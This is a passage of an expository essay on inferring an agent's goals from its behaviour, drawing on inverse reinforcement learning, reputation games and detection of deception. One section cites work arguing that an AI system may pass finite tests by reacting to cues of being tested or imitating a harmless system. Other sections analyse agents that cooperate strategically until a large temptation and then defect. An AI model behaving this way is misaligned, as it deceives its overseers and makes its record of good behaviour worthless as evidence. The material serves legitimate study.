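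A tie of this kind is harmless if the two theories make the same predictions about everything. No data can then change their relative probability, but as the online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, that probability is also irrelevant in practice. The opportunist and the committed partner make the same predictions only about the situations observed so far. More observations of those situations won't change their relative probability either, but the forecast for T = 15 depends on it.

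### Comparing the types in pairs

An observer can check for this problem in three steps:

1. For each type, calculate the probability of each action in every situation that the record covers.
2. Do the same for the situation to be forecast.
3. Compare the types two at a time, and look for pairs that agree in the first calculation and differ in the second.

The record cannot help the observer choose between the types in such a pair. Here is the check for six types of partner, with β = 1:

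| Type | Cooperates once at T = 3 | Cooperates in all twenty rounds | Defects at T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| Committed partner (inner cost 20) | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
| Mildly committed partner (inner cost 4) | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.731 |
| Patient opportunist (discount factor 0.95) | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.007 |
| Opportunist who sees a two-thirds chance of going unnoticed | 0.731 | 0.002 | Almost 1 |
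| Impatient opportunist (discount factor 0.5) | 0.269 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Twenty rounds of cooperation nearly rule out the last two types but barely separate the other four. The forecasts for T = 15 differ by at least 26 percentage points in five of the six pairs these four types form. The exception is the committed partner and the patient opportunist, who would both almost certainly cooperate. An observer who only needs a forecast for T = 15 does not need to tell these two apart, but the difference would matter at T = 25, where the patient opportunist would defect and the committed partner would not.

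The longer the record, the closer two types must be to count as agreeing. The difference between 0.999 and almost 1 is negligible over 20 rounds, but over 20,000 rounds it would nearly rule out the opportunist if the noise assumption was right. The check also covers only the types on the observer's list.

Tests of AI systems have the same limitation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that compliance in a finite set of tests does not establish whether a system is aligned, meaning that it would also follow the intended norms outside the tests. The proof assumes that the tests cover only some possible interactions, that systems may respond to cues correlated with being tested, and that at least two hypotheses about the system predict the same behaviour in the tests but different behaviour elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last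 assumption, whether the match is accidental or the system is deliberately imitating a harmless one. The theorem does not show how common such pairs of hypotheses are, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that behavioural tests are useless.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider every possible reward function rather than a short list of six types. They work out which reward functions an observer could never tell apart, even with unlimited data from one environment.

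Their answer depends on how the agent chooses. If it follows the softmax rule, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by some combination of two changes, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also define. One is potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. To see why potential shaping doesn't change the agent's behaviour, suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in one state and zero everywhere else. The agent gets an extra reward of 9 for entering that state and loses 10 when it leaves a round later. Discounted to the time of entry, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the extra reward, so the agent behaves as before.

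The other change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of 4 for A and nothing for B gives an average of 2, and so does a reward of 4 for B and nothing for A. An observer cannot tell from the agent's choices which of these two rewards it has.

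This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the surviving reward functions all rank the agent's possible policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this is no longer guaranteed if the environment's dynamics or the discount factor change. If the action starts leading to A every time, it is worth 4 under one reward function and nothing under the other. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the payment of 10 is worth only 5 at the time of entry, so the loan yields a profit of 4 and gives the agent a new reason to enter the state.

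They also measure how far apart the surviving reward functions can be in the new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance can reach 1 even if the dynamics or the discount factor change only slightly, though for the discount factor the agent's actions must have some effect on what happens next. The distance can be this large because the loans have no size limit. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.91, a loan with Φ = 10 leaves the agent 0.1 worse off. A loan with Φ = 1,000,000 leaves it 10,000 worse off, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

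This is a worst case, and an observer can usually dismiss rewards of a million. But the problem also affects the partner in a more ordinary way. S′-redistribution allows any change to the reward for an event that never happens in the observed environment. If defection has always ended the relationship, the observer cannot learn from the partner's choices how much it would enjoy defecting without ending the relationship, which would matter if the observer became more forgiving.

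Agents that always choose their best option reveal even less. Someone who always picks tea when offered tea, coffee or water does not show which of the other two they would choose if the tea ran out. A softmax agent does reveal this, because its mistakes favour the better of the two. But the observer has to see enough mistakes to measure their frequency. At T = 3, an opportunist would take about 1,100 rounds on average to make its first mistake, and a committed partner would take about 500 billion.

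These results assume exponential discounting, like the partner's factor of 0.9 per round. Hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a payoff t rounds away by 1/(1 + kt), seems to describe people better. Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying the membership has a payoff of −1, exercising one step later has a payoff of −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home. A partner who discounts like this could sincerely intend to cooperate in the next round and then defect when it arrives. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify even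 their best policy.

Data from several environments can narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the dynamics of those environments. But the partner's twenty rounds all come from one environment.

### Trading goals against mistakes

So far the observer has known how much choice noise to assume. If β is also unknown, a change in the goal can exactly offset a change in β. At T = 3, an opportunist loses 7 by defecting and a committed partner loses 27. The chance of defecting by mistake depends on β times the loss, so an opportunist with β = 1 and a committed partner with β = 7/27, or about 0.26, would defect equally often. No record at T = 3, however long, could separate the two. But at T = 15, the opportunist would defect with probability 99.3% and the committed partner with probability 2%.

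Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of β does not affect the inferred ranking of policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent. This result holds here, since both partners prefer cooperating at T = 3, so the error matters only when the temptation changes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise the problem by describing an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Unlike the ambiguity in an optimal agent's rewards, this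 ambiguity can remain even if the observer watches the agent in every possible environment.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and argue that this does not help. The policy itself yields at least three very simple explanations:

- The agent wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
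- The agent's only reward is for doing what the policy prescribes, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent's only penalty is for doing what the policy prescribes, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing both the goal and the skill in a reasonable explanation also gives one that is about equally simple. A person who seems to want money and to be fairly good at getting it might instead want to lose money and be just as bad at losing it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that cannot come from behaviour, such as a view about which actions count as mistakes.

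Their argument about simplicity is less secure than the one-line proof. It depends on the programming language, as they acknowledge, and they give only informal reasons for thinking that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the three above. One could argue in the same way that physics should replace its laws with a list of everything that happens, and few physicists would stop preferring simple laws because of that. The point about reversed explanations does not depend on the simplicity argument.

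The result also matters less for forecasting what someone will do than for helping them get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and so can predict its actions perfectly. A partner who wanted to lose money but was always wrong about how to do it would act like an opportunist at every temptation, so a forecaster could ignore the difference between them.

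But an observer who has seen only T = 3 does not know the whole policy. A partner who cooperates regardless of the rewards and an opportunist fit the twenty rounds about equally well, but they would act differently at T = 15. To choose between them, the observer has to assume something about how carefully the partner weighs its options. Evidence about this can come from outside the relationship. For example, a supplier who bargains hard over every price is probably not cooperating out of habit, although it could still be committed.

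### Known goals and unknown beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's action in a new environment can be unpredictable even when the observer knows exactly what the agent wants and the agent never makes mistakes. This is because the agent's past behaviour does not settle what it believes about the new environment.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works in the ordinary population, which Bellot and colleagues call being "grounded". The patients fall into five equally common groups that differ in ways nobody can observe directly:

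| Group | Good blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

Suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Nothing changes for groups 1 and 4. For the other three groups, the data do not show how the treatments work when blood pressure is good. If the AI believes that A would cure none of these groups and that B would cure groups 3 and 5, it expects 20% of all patients to recover with A and 80% with B, so it chooses B. If it believes that A would cure all three groups and B none of them, it expects 80% to recover with A and 40% with B, so it chooses A. Both sets of beliefs fit the original data perfectly.

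Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose A if

P(recovery and good blood pressure, with B) > P(recovery and good blood pressure, with A) + P(poor blood pressure, with A)

where all the probabilities come from the original population. The inequality compares the worst case for B with the best case for A. It assumes that B would cure none of the patients whose blood pressure used to be poor, and that A would cure all of them. If B still comes out ahead, no beliefs that fit the data could make the AI prefer A. When the AI also sees other information about a patient, the calculation uses the probabilities of that information too, and divides each side by a factor that depends on them.

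Here 40% of the population has good blood pressure. B cures all of these patients, and A cures half of them, or 20% of the population. The other 60% have poor blood pressure. In the worst case for B, A cures all of that 60% and B cures none, so B's advantage over A is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for A, B cures all of them and A cures none, so A's advantage over B is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

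The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in the data. If 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure and the cure rates among them stayed the same, the comparison would be 0.9 against 0.45 + 0.1, and the observer could rule out A. With these cure rates, the condition holds only when more than two-thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure.

The bounds get looser as the observer assumes less:

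| Assumption about the AI | Worst case for B | Worst case for A |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the treatments' original effects exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs about those effects may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is satisfied at least 90% of the time when patients recover | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It knows that blood pressure has changed, but not how | −1 | −1 |

A figure of −1 means the data provide no information about the AI's choice, because recovery rates cannot differ by more than 1. Evidence that the AI is grounded in several environments tightens the bounds.

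The partner's beliefs could matter in the same way. Suppose the partner is certainly an opportunist, but it believes the observer would sue over a loss of 15 but not over a loss of 3. If it expects a lawsuit to cost it 8, defecting at T = 15 is worth only 7, so it would cooperate. Its behaviour over twenty rounds at T = 3 would be the same whether or not it held this belief.

The observer of the partner also has less information than the observer of the medical AI. Bellot and colleagues assume that the data include every decision at least occasionally, so the observer can see what follows from each. The partner has never defected, so the observer cannot learn from its record what happens after a defection.

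### Payoffs behind equilibrium play

In a game, each player's best action also depends on what the other does, so an observer may want to infer both players' payoffs. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) estimate the feasible payoff set, which contains all the payoffs that would make the observed play an equilibrium. They assume that the two players are in equilibrium and that the observer sees only their actions. The set always includes payoffs of zero for every outcome, just as rewards of zero always fit a single agent's behaviour.

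The observer learns more when a player varies their actions. If a player always chooses one of two actions, the observer can conclude only that it is at least as good for that player as the other. If the player sometimes chooses each, both must be equally good. A partner that always cooperates at T = 3 therefore has a threshold for defecting of at least 3, assuming it makes no mistakes. A partner willing to either cooperate or defect at T = 3 would have a threshold of exactly 3.

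This makes estimation hard, because a player who never takes an action and one who takes it very rarely can look the same in a finite record. An observer needs 29 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing an action that a player takes one time in ten, and 299 if the player takes it one time in a hundred. Barbara and colleagues prove that no fixed number of observations is enough for every case.

The problem becomes solvable if every action in use has at least some minimum probability, or if the players' strategies may fall short of the best available by a small amount, α. In the second case, the number of observations required grows in proportion to

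(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

where n is the number of actions, ε is the acceptable error in the payoffs and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many observations, and halving α takes twice as many. For small errors, Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The formula describes how quickly an observer can learn the feasible set, but not how large the set is. An observer who knew the set perfectly would still know only that the partner's threshold was at least 3, which is true of both the opportunist, whose threshold is 10, and the committed partner, whose threshold is 30.

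Noisy play can reveal more. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both follow the softmax rule with a known amount of noise. An observer can then work out how much better one action is than another from how often the player takes each. If the players have m and n actions, this gives m + n − 2 equations. With three actions each, there are four equations for nine unknown payoffs, so the observer cannot recover the whole payoff table without further assumptions.

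Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. For example, if a firm's payoff depends on its revenue and market share, the observer has to estimate only how much the firm cares about each. The weights are unique if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. When there are fewer, the method produces a set designed to contain all the weights that fit. The partner's choices at T = 3 provide only one equation, which is of little use until the observer has seen enough mistakes to estimate how often they happen.

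### What the surviving goals rule out

An observer who cannot identify an agent's goal can still make a forecast if all the surviving goals lead to the same action. Suppose the observer has narrowed the partner down to the opportunist and the committed partner, but has no idea how likely each one is. The chance of defection must then lie between the chances for the two types:

| Temptation | Committed partner defects | Opportunist defects |
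|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 0% | 0.7% |
| 8 | Almost 0% | 11.9% |
| 15 | Almost 0% | 99.3% |
| 25 | 0.7% | Almost 100% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At T = 5 the chance of defection is below 1% whatever the prior, and at T = 40 defection is almost certain. The observer needs a prior only for temptations in between. At T = 8 a very rough prior is enough, because no prior gives a forecast above 12%.

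At T = 15 the range covers almost every forecast, so the observer has to narrow it or choose a point within it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* describes two ways to choose a policy when several reward functions fit the observed behaviour. One limits the loss under the least favourable reward function, and the other does well on average across all of them. Averaging requires a weight for each reward function, so a forecaster who uses the second method needs a prior again.

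Known incentives are a better way to narrow the range, because they limit what the surviving types could gain by defecting. Suppose the observer finds that the contract makes the partner pay 12 if it defects in the round at T = 15. An opportunist would then get 15 − 12 = 3 from defecting and 10 from cooperating, so it would defect with a probability of about 0.1%. The committed partner would be even less likely to defect. The observer still does not know which type the partner is, but both types face the same choice as in the first twenty rounds. The clean record is therefore good evidence about the next round, as long as the partner believes that the observer could collect the penalty.

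## When the other agent knows it is being judged

At T = 3, both types of partner cooperate because it suits them, so the opportunist's goal stays hidden without any intent to deceive. But an opportunist that knows it is being judged may choose to pool with committed partners, passing up a gain now so that the observer mistakes it for one of them and trusts it with more later. To interpret an action, the observer therefore has to consider what the partner wanted it to believe, as well as what the partner gained directly.

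### A trust game with two rounds

Suppose that only two rounds remain, and that in each one the observer decides whether to trust the partner, for example by sending a deposit. If the observer declines, both get nothing in that round. If it trusts the partner, the payoffs are:

| | Observer | Opportunist, round one (T = 3) | Opportunist, round two (T = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
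| Partner defects | −10 | 3 | 15 |

The committed partner subtracts its usual 20 from the payoff for defecting, so it cooperates in both rounds. Both sides know the temptations in advance. The partner applies a discount factor of 0.9 to the second round, and the observer starts with a probability of 0.2 that the partner is an opportunist. To keep the calculation simple, neither type makes mistakes.

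The game is easiest to solve from the end. In round two, an opportunist takes the 15 because there are no later rounds in which defecting could hurt it. If c is the probability that the partner is committed, trusting it is worth 2c − 10(1 − c) = 12c − 10 to the observer. The observer trusts only if c is at least 5/6, or about 0.833, so its starting belief of 0.8 is slightly too low.

An opportunist that defects in round one gets 3 but reveals its type, so it gets nothing in round two. If it cooperates, it gets 1 now and possibly 15 in round two, which is worth 13.5 now. It is not stable for every opportunist to defect in round one, or for every opportunist to cooperate. If they all defected, cooperation would prove commitment and the observer would trust again, so an opportunist could earn 14.5 by cooperating first. If they all cooperated, the observer would learn nothing and would decline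 in round two, so an opportunist would do better to take the 3.

In equilibrium, both sides randomise. The opportunist cooperates in round one with a probability x that makes the observer just willing to trust again:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2x) = 5/6, so x = 0.8

After seeing cooperation, the observer trusts again with a probability p that leaves the opportunist indifferent between defecting and cooperating in round one:

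3 = 1 + 13.5p, so p = 2/13.5, or about 0.15

The 0.8 could also describe a population in which four out of five opportunists wait for the larger prize, so no individual partner has to choose at random.

Cooperation in round one raises the observer's belief in commitment only from 0.80 to 0.833. If opportunists ignored the observer's judgement, they would all take the 3, and cooperation would prove commitment. Trusting in round one is still worthwhile, because 96% of partners cooperate and the observer earns 0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 10 = 1.52 on average. In round two, the observer earns nothing on average, and committed partners lose out as well because it turns them away about 85% of the time.

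An observer who is more trusting at the start learns even less. With a prior of 0.1 that the agent is an opportunist, the observer would be willing to trust in round two without further evidence. Every opportunist would cooperate in round one, leaving that probability at 0.1, and then defect. If the temptation T were 20 in round two, opportunists would still cooperate 80% of the time in round one, because that figure depends on the observer's payoffs and prior. The observer would trust less often, about 11% of the time.

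### Underestimating the partner's foresight

Suppose a modeller assumes that opportunists plan only one round at a time. With β = 1, an opportunist would compare a payoff of 1 for cooperating in the first round with 3 for defecting, and would cooperate with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12. One act of cooperation would then raise the modeller's belief that the other agent is committed from 0.8 to 0.97. Leaving aside mistakes in round two, the modeller would expect to earn about 1.65 by trusting again, and so would do it.

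A far-sighted opportunist who knows this will cooperate in round one and defect in round two. The modeller's belief should have stayed at 0.8, and it loses 0.4 on average by trusting again. It still earns 1.6 over both rounds, slightly more than in equilibrium, because its gullibility gives every opportunist a reason to cooperate in round one. But if the loss from defection in round two grew in proportion to the temptation, to 50 instead of 10, the modeller would still trust and lose an average of 8.4 in that round.

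### Cooperation that collapses near the end

A partner can keep up this kind of cooperation for much longer than one round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study two players who know how many rounds they will play. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a > 1 and the other gets b < 0. Both should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. Yet in experiments people often cooperate for some time.

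Kreps and colleagues resolve the puzzle by adding a small doubt. One player gives a probability δ to the possibility that the other can only play "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. A rational player who departs from tit for tat gives itself away, and both sides defect from then on. Defecting therefore earns it at most a. Continuing to imitate tit for tat keeps cooperation alive, which is worth more when more rounds remain. The rational player is certain to keep imitating as long as the number of rounds left is greater than

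(2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 72 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the other player would learn nothing about its opponent's type from the first 928. A longer game would add more uninformative rounds without making the final stretch any safer. The formula gives only an upper limit, and Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which defection should appear only in the last round.

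The pretence can continue even if it fools nobody. Suppose the second player knows that the first is not restricted to tit for tat, but the first is unsure whether the second knows. The first player keeps pretending to be restricted to it, hoping to deceive the second, who acts as if deceived because both benefit from cooperation. An outsider who saw them cooperate could not conclude that either trusted the other.

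The kind of doubt matters, however. Kreps and colleagues find that both players defect throughout if they are unsure only about one side's payoffs in each round, such as whether that side enjoys mutual cooperation. The player whose payoffs are known would defect in the last round, so cooperation unravels backwards from there. The trust game avoids this problem because the observer has no temptation to defect and gains by trusting anyone who will cooperate. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) likewise shows that a little doubt about payoffs can make a reputation worth building in another finite game. Andreoni and Miller tested the prisoner's dilemma model directly in an experiment, reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it predicted behaviour well.

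Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyses how people build credibility and when they benefit from exploiting it. One agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The second agent therefore benefits from providing accurate information or useful services for a while, and in some situations it then gains by exploiting its reputation.

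In the trust game, an opportunist builds its reputation by cooperating in round one, which earns it 1 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. It would give up as much as 13.5, rather than 2, if that guaranteed trust in round two. Cooperation would prove commitment only if defecting in round one earned more than 14.5, so a far-sighted opponent can easily pass tests that offer small rewards for defecting.

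These predictions also depend on how a relationship can end. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) adds a rule that determines after each round whether the game continues, and finds that the choice of rule can change the standard predictions, including those for a trust game.

### Imitating another type

An agent can also pose as a type that the observer treats more favourably for as long as they interact. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example with a poacher and a defender. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Here the defender leads by deciding how often to patrol each of two areas, and the poacher then attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices:

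| | Defender | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol 1, attack 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Patrol 1, attack 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Patrol 2, attack 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patrol 2, attack 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known type A, the defender should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Attacking area 1 is then worth 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 3 = 0 to the poacher, and attacking area 2 is worth 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0. By convention, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so the poacher attacks area 1 and the defender gets 1/2. Against a known type B, the defender should patrol each area half the time. The poacher again gets 0 from either attack and chooses area 1, so the defender gets 0.

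The defender could try to learn the attacker's type by patrolling area 1 for 60% of the time and watching the response. An honest type A would attack area 1, and a type B would attack area 2. But if a type A attacks area 2 during this period, the defender will mistake it for type B and divide its patrols equally. Attacking area 1 is then worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1 to the type A attacker. Its utility rises from 0 to 1, while the defender's payoff against it falls from 1/2 to 0.

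Gan and colleagues remove the incentive by changing how the defender treats type B. If the defender patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, a real type B will attack area 2. A type A pretending to be type B must do the same, for an expected payoff of 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × (−1) = −1/3. Type A gets 0 by behaving honestly, so it stops pretending. The change lowers the defender's payoff against type B from 0 to −0.005 but restores its payoff of 1/2 against type A. The defender's average payoff is then 0.2475, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception or uses the best single strategy against both types.

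This solution works because the impostor has to act like type B for as long as it wants to be treated as type B. An opportunist, however, only has to imitate a committed partner until the large temptation arrives, and the observer has already lost 10 by the time it sees the difference.

Committing to a policy in advance does carry over to the trust game. If the observer could bind itself to trust again with a probability slightly above 2/13.5 after the partner cooperates, every opportunist would cooperate in round one. The observer would then earn about 2 − 0.15 × 0.4 = 1.94 over the two rounds, up from 1.52. But it would learn nothing about the partner's type, and it would have to keep its commitment in round two even though trusting then loses 0.4 on average.

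If the follower cannot lie about its type, a computer can find the leader's best policy quickly by treating each type separately. Gan and colleagues prove that when the follower may lie, no efficient algorithm can find even a good approximation unless P = NP. They avoid this problem by letting the leader randomise over strategies for each reported type and requiring that every type do best by reporting honestly.

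Deception can greatly harm the leader, but it sometimes helps. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower pretends to like mutual cooperation. The leader then feels safe enough to cooperate, and the follower must cooperate too to keep up the act, so both do better than if they had defected. A follower may also have more ways to pretend than the leader's list of types suggests. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) considers a follower who aims for its favorite among all the outcomes it could trick the leader into learning.

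### Depth of mentalising

To deceive an observer, an agent has to predict how the observer will interpret its actions. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) rank agents by "depth of mentalising", the number of layers of beliefs about beliefs they can represent. An agent at depth −1 does not model others. An agent at depth 0 assumes that others are at depth −1 and infers their goals by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. An agent at depth 1 assumes that others are at depth 0, so it can predict how its actions will change their beliefs.

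The researchers simulated an ultimatum game with twelve rounds. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and the receiver accepts or rejects. If the receiver rejects, both get nothing. A receiver at depth 0 considers three types of sender: one that makes random offers, and two self-interested ones that want to keep at least 0.1 and 0.5 of the money, respectively. Rejecting a low offer leads a self-interested sender to offer more but has no effect on a random one, so if the receiver believes the sender is random, its best policy is to accept any offer.

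A sender at depth 1 exploits this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender at depth −1 would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver still believes the sender is random, because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. On average, the depth 1 sender keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if the sender's threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if it is 0.5.

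More data would not help this receiver. Every sender on its list ignores the receiver's beliefs, so updating the probabilities cannot lead it to the true explanation. Alon and colleagues explain that this is a general limit of such models. An agent can represent only agents shallower than itself, because representing a deeper one would require representing its own reasoning inside the other's mind, which leads to a paradox of self-reference. A shallower agent might still predict a deeper one by luck, if somebody had put a policy such as "start generous, then cut" on its list.

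Greater depth does not settle the matter either, as the two-round trust game shows:

| Depth | Player | Expects | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Opportunist | Nothing about the observer | Defects in round one |
| 0 | Observer | Opportunists defect in round one | Trusts again after cooperation |
| 1 | Opportunist | The observer trusts again | Cooperates, then defects |
| 2 | Observer | Opportunists cooperate in round one | Declines in round two |
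| 3 | Opportunist | The observer declines | Defects in round one |

At depth 3 the opportunist does the same as at depth −1, and the cycle begins again. Thinking one step further helps the observer only if it knows the depth at which the partner stopped. Computing an equilibrium avoids the cycle by solving for both sides' strategies together, but each side then has to know the other's possible payoffs and the prior.

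### Noticing deception without understanding it

A receiver may be able to tell that something is wrong even if it cannot work out what the sender is doing. Alon and colleagues gave their receiver an anomaly detector that applies two tests to each type on the list.

The first test compares the opponent's actions with what the type would typically do. For a type whose actions depend on earlier rounds, the detector simulates many sequences of actions and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. It then checks whether the observed sequence compresses by a similar amount. A supposedly random sender who keeps repeating the same low offer fails, because repetitive sequences compress more than random ones. The second test compares the receiver's total earnings with the totals it would expect against that type.

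The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. When no types remain, it stops using its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a fallback policy. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every offer from then on. This hurts the receiver too, but a deeper sender can simulate the receiver and foresee the refusals, so it has a reason not to provoke them.

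In the simulations, senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and leave the receiver a more plausible total. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The detector also helped in a zero-sum game in which one player knew which of two payoff tables applied and the other had to guess. A player at depth 1 bluffed about the table, but an opponent at depth 2 saw through it and won 2 points a round. With the detector, the bluffer noticed that its opponent was behaving oddly and went back to honest play, and neither side then gained from the other.

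The detector's settings are hard to choose. A strict detector mistakes random senders for impostors and ends interactions that would have been profitable. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half against the impostor with the lower threshold, and no setting worked best against every sender. The impostors also knew how the detector worked, so they could take as much as possible without setting it off. Alon and colleagues add that a mismatch may come from an innocent mistake or a poor model of an honest opponent, which the detector cannot distinguish from deception.

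Conditional defection is even harder to detect, because the partner would pass both tests in every round until it defected. The detector catches the sender in the ultimatum game because it takes a little extra along the way, whereas an opportunist takes nothing extra until T = 15. Alon and colleagues recognise the danger of a ruse that ends in last-minute betrayal, and say their framework should also guard against it.

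### Limits on predicting a rational opponent

Starting with a very long list of strategies and letting experience decide among them may not avoid these problems. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem assumes that the true strategy is on the list, which is hard to ensure when both players learn and choose their best responses. Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) proves that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not play.

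A later paper, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), gives a simple example. Two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and each is sure that the other picks heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each estimates that probability from past rounds and plays the best response, which can change whenever the estimate does, so neither player uses a fixed probability. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that it is more sophisticated than the other.

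The general proof relies on what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player always plays heads, the evil twin of that strategy always plays tails, and a first player who learned to predict the twin would see that always playing heads was a mistake. Suppose a list of strategies contains a twin for every strategy on it, and the players can learn to predict everything on the list. Then no strategy on the list can be a best response. Even a careful modeller's list therefore omits the true strategy, because a player who best responds to the list must use a strategy outside it.

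Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to predict only rational play. An evil twin often harms itself as well as its opponent, which a rational player would not do. Learning is therefore possible in many coordination games, where both players gain by fitting their actions together, but the problem remains in games like matching pennies. The trust game resembles both kinds of game. A committed partner and the observer both gain from trust, but an opportunist wants the observer's trust in exactly the round when the observer should withhold it. The opportunist's behaviour is therefore probably harder to predict.

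*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines a class of strategies that includes everything a computer program could play, together with the best responses to any reasonable prior over the class. It avoids the paradox of self-reference with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs, including themselves. In a known repeated game, players who use this class eventually come close to an equilibrium. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning a computer can approximate them ever more closely but cannot determine how close it has come. The result shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle but does not give an observer a practical way to achieve it.

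Uncertainty about payoffs makes prediction difficult whatever the players believe. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, imagine two people who play matching pennies every day for treats such as ice cream and crisps, without knowing how much the other likes each treat. If A expects B to play tails, A has a definite best response. If B predicts that response, B also has a definite best reply, which may not be tails. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two actions are worth exactly the same to them. If tastes vary continuously, the chance of such a tie is zero.

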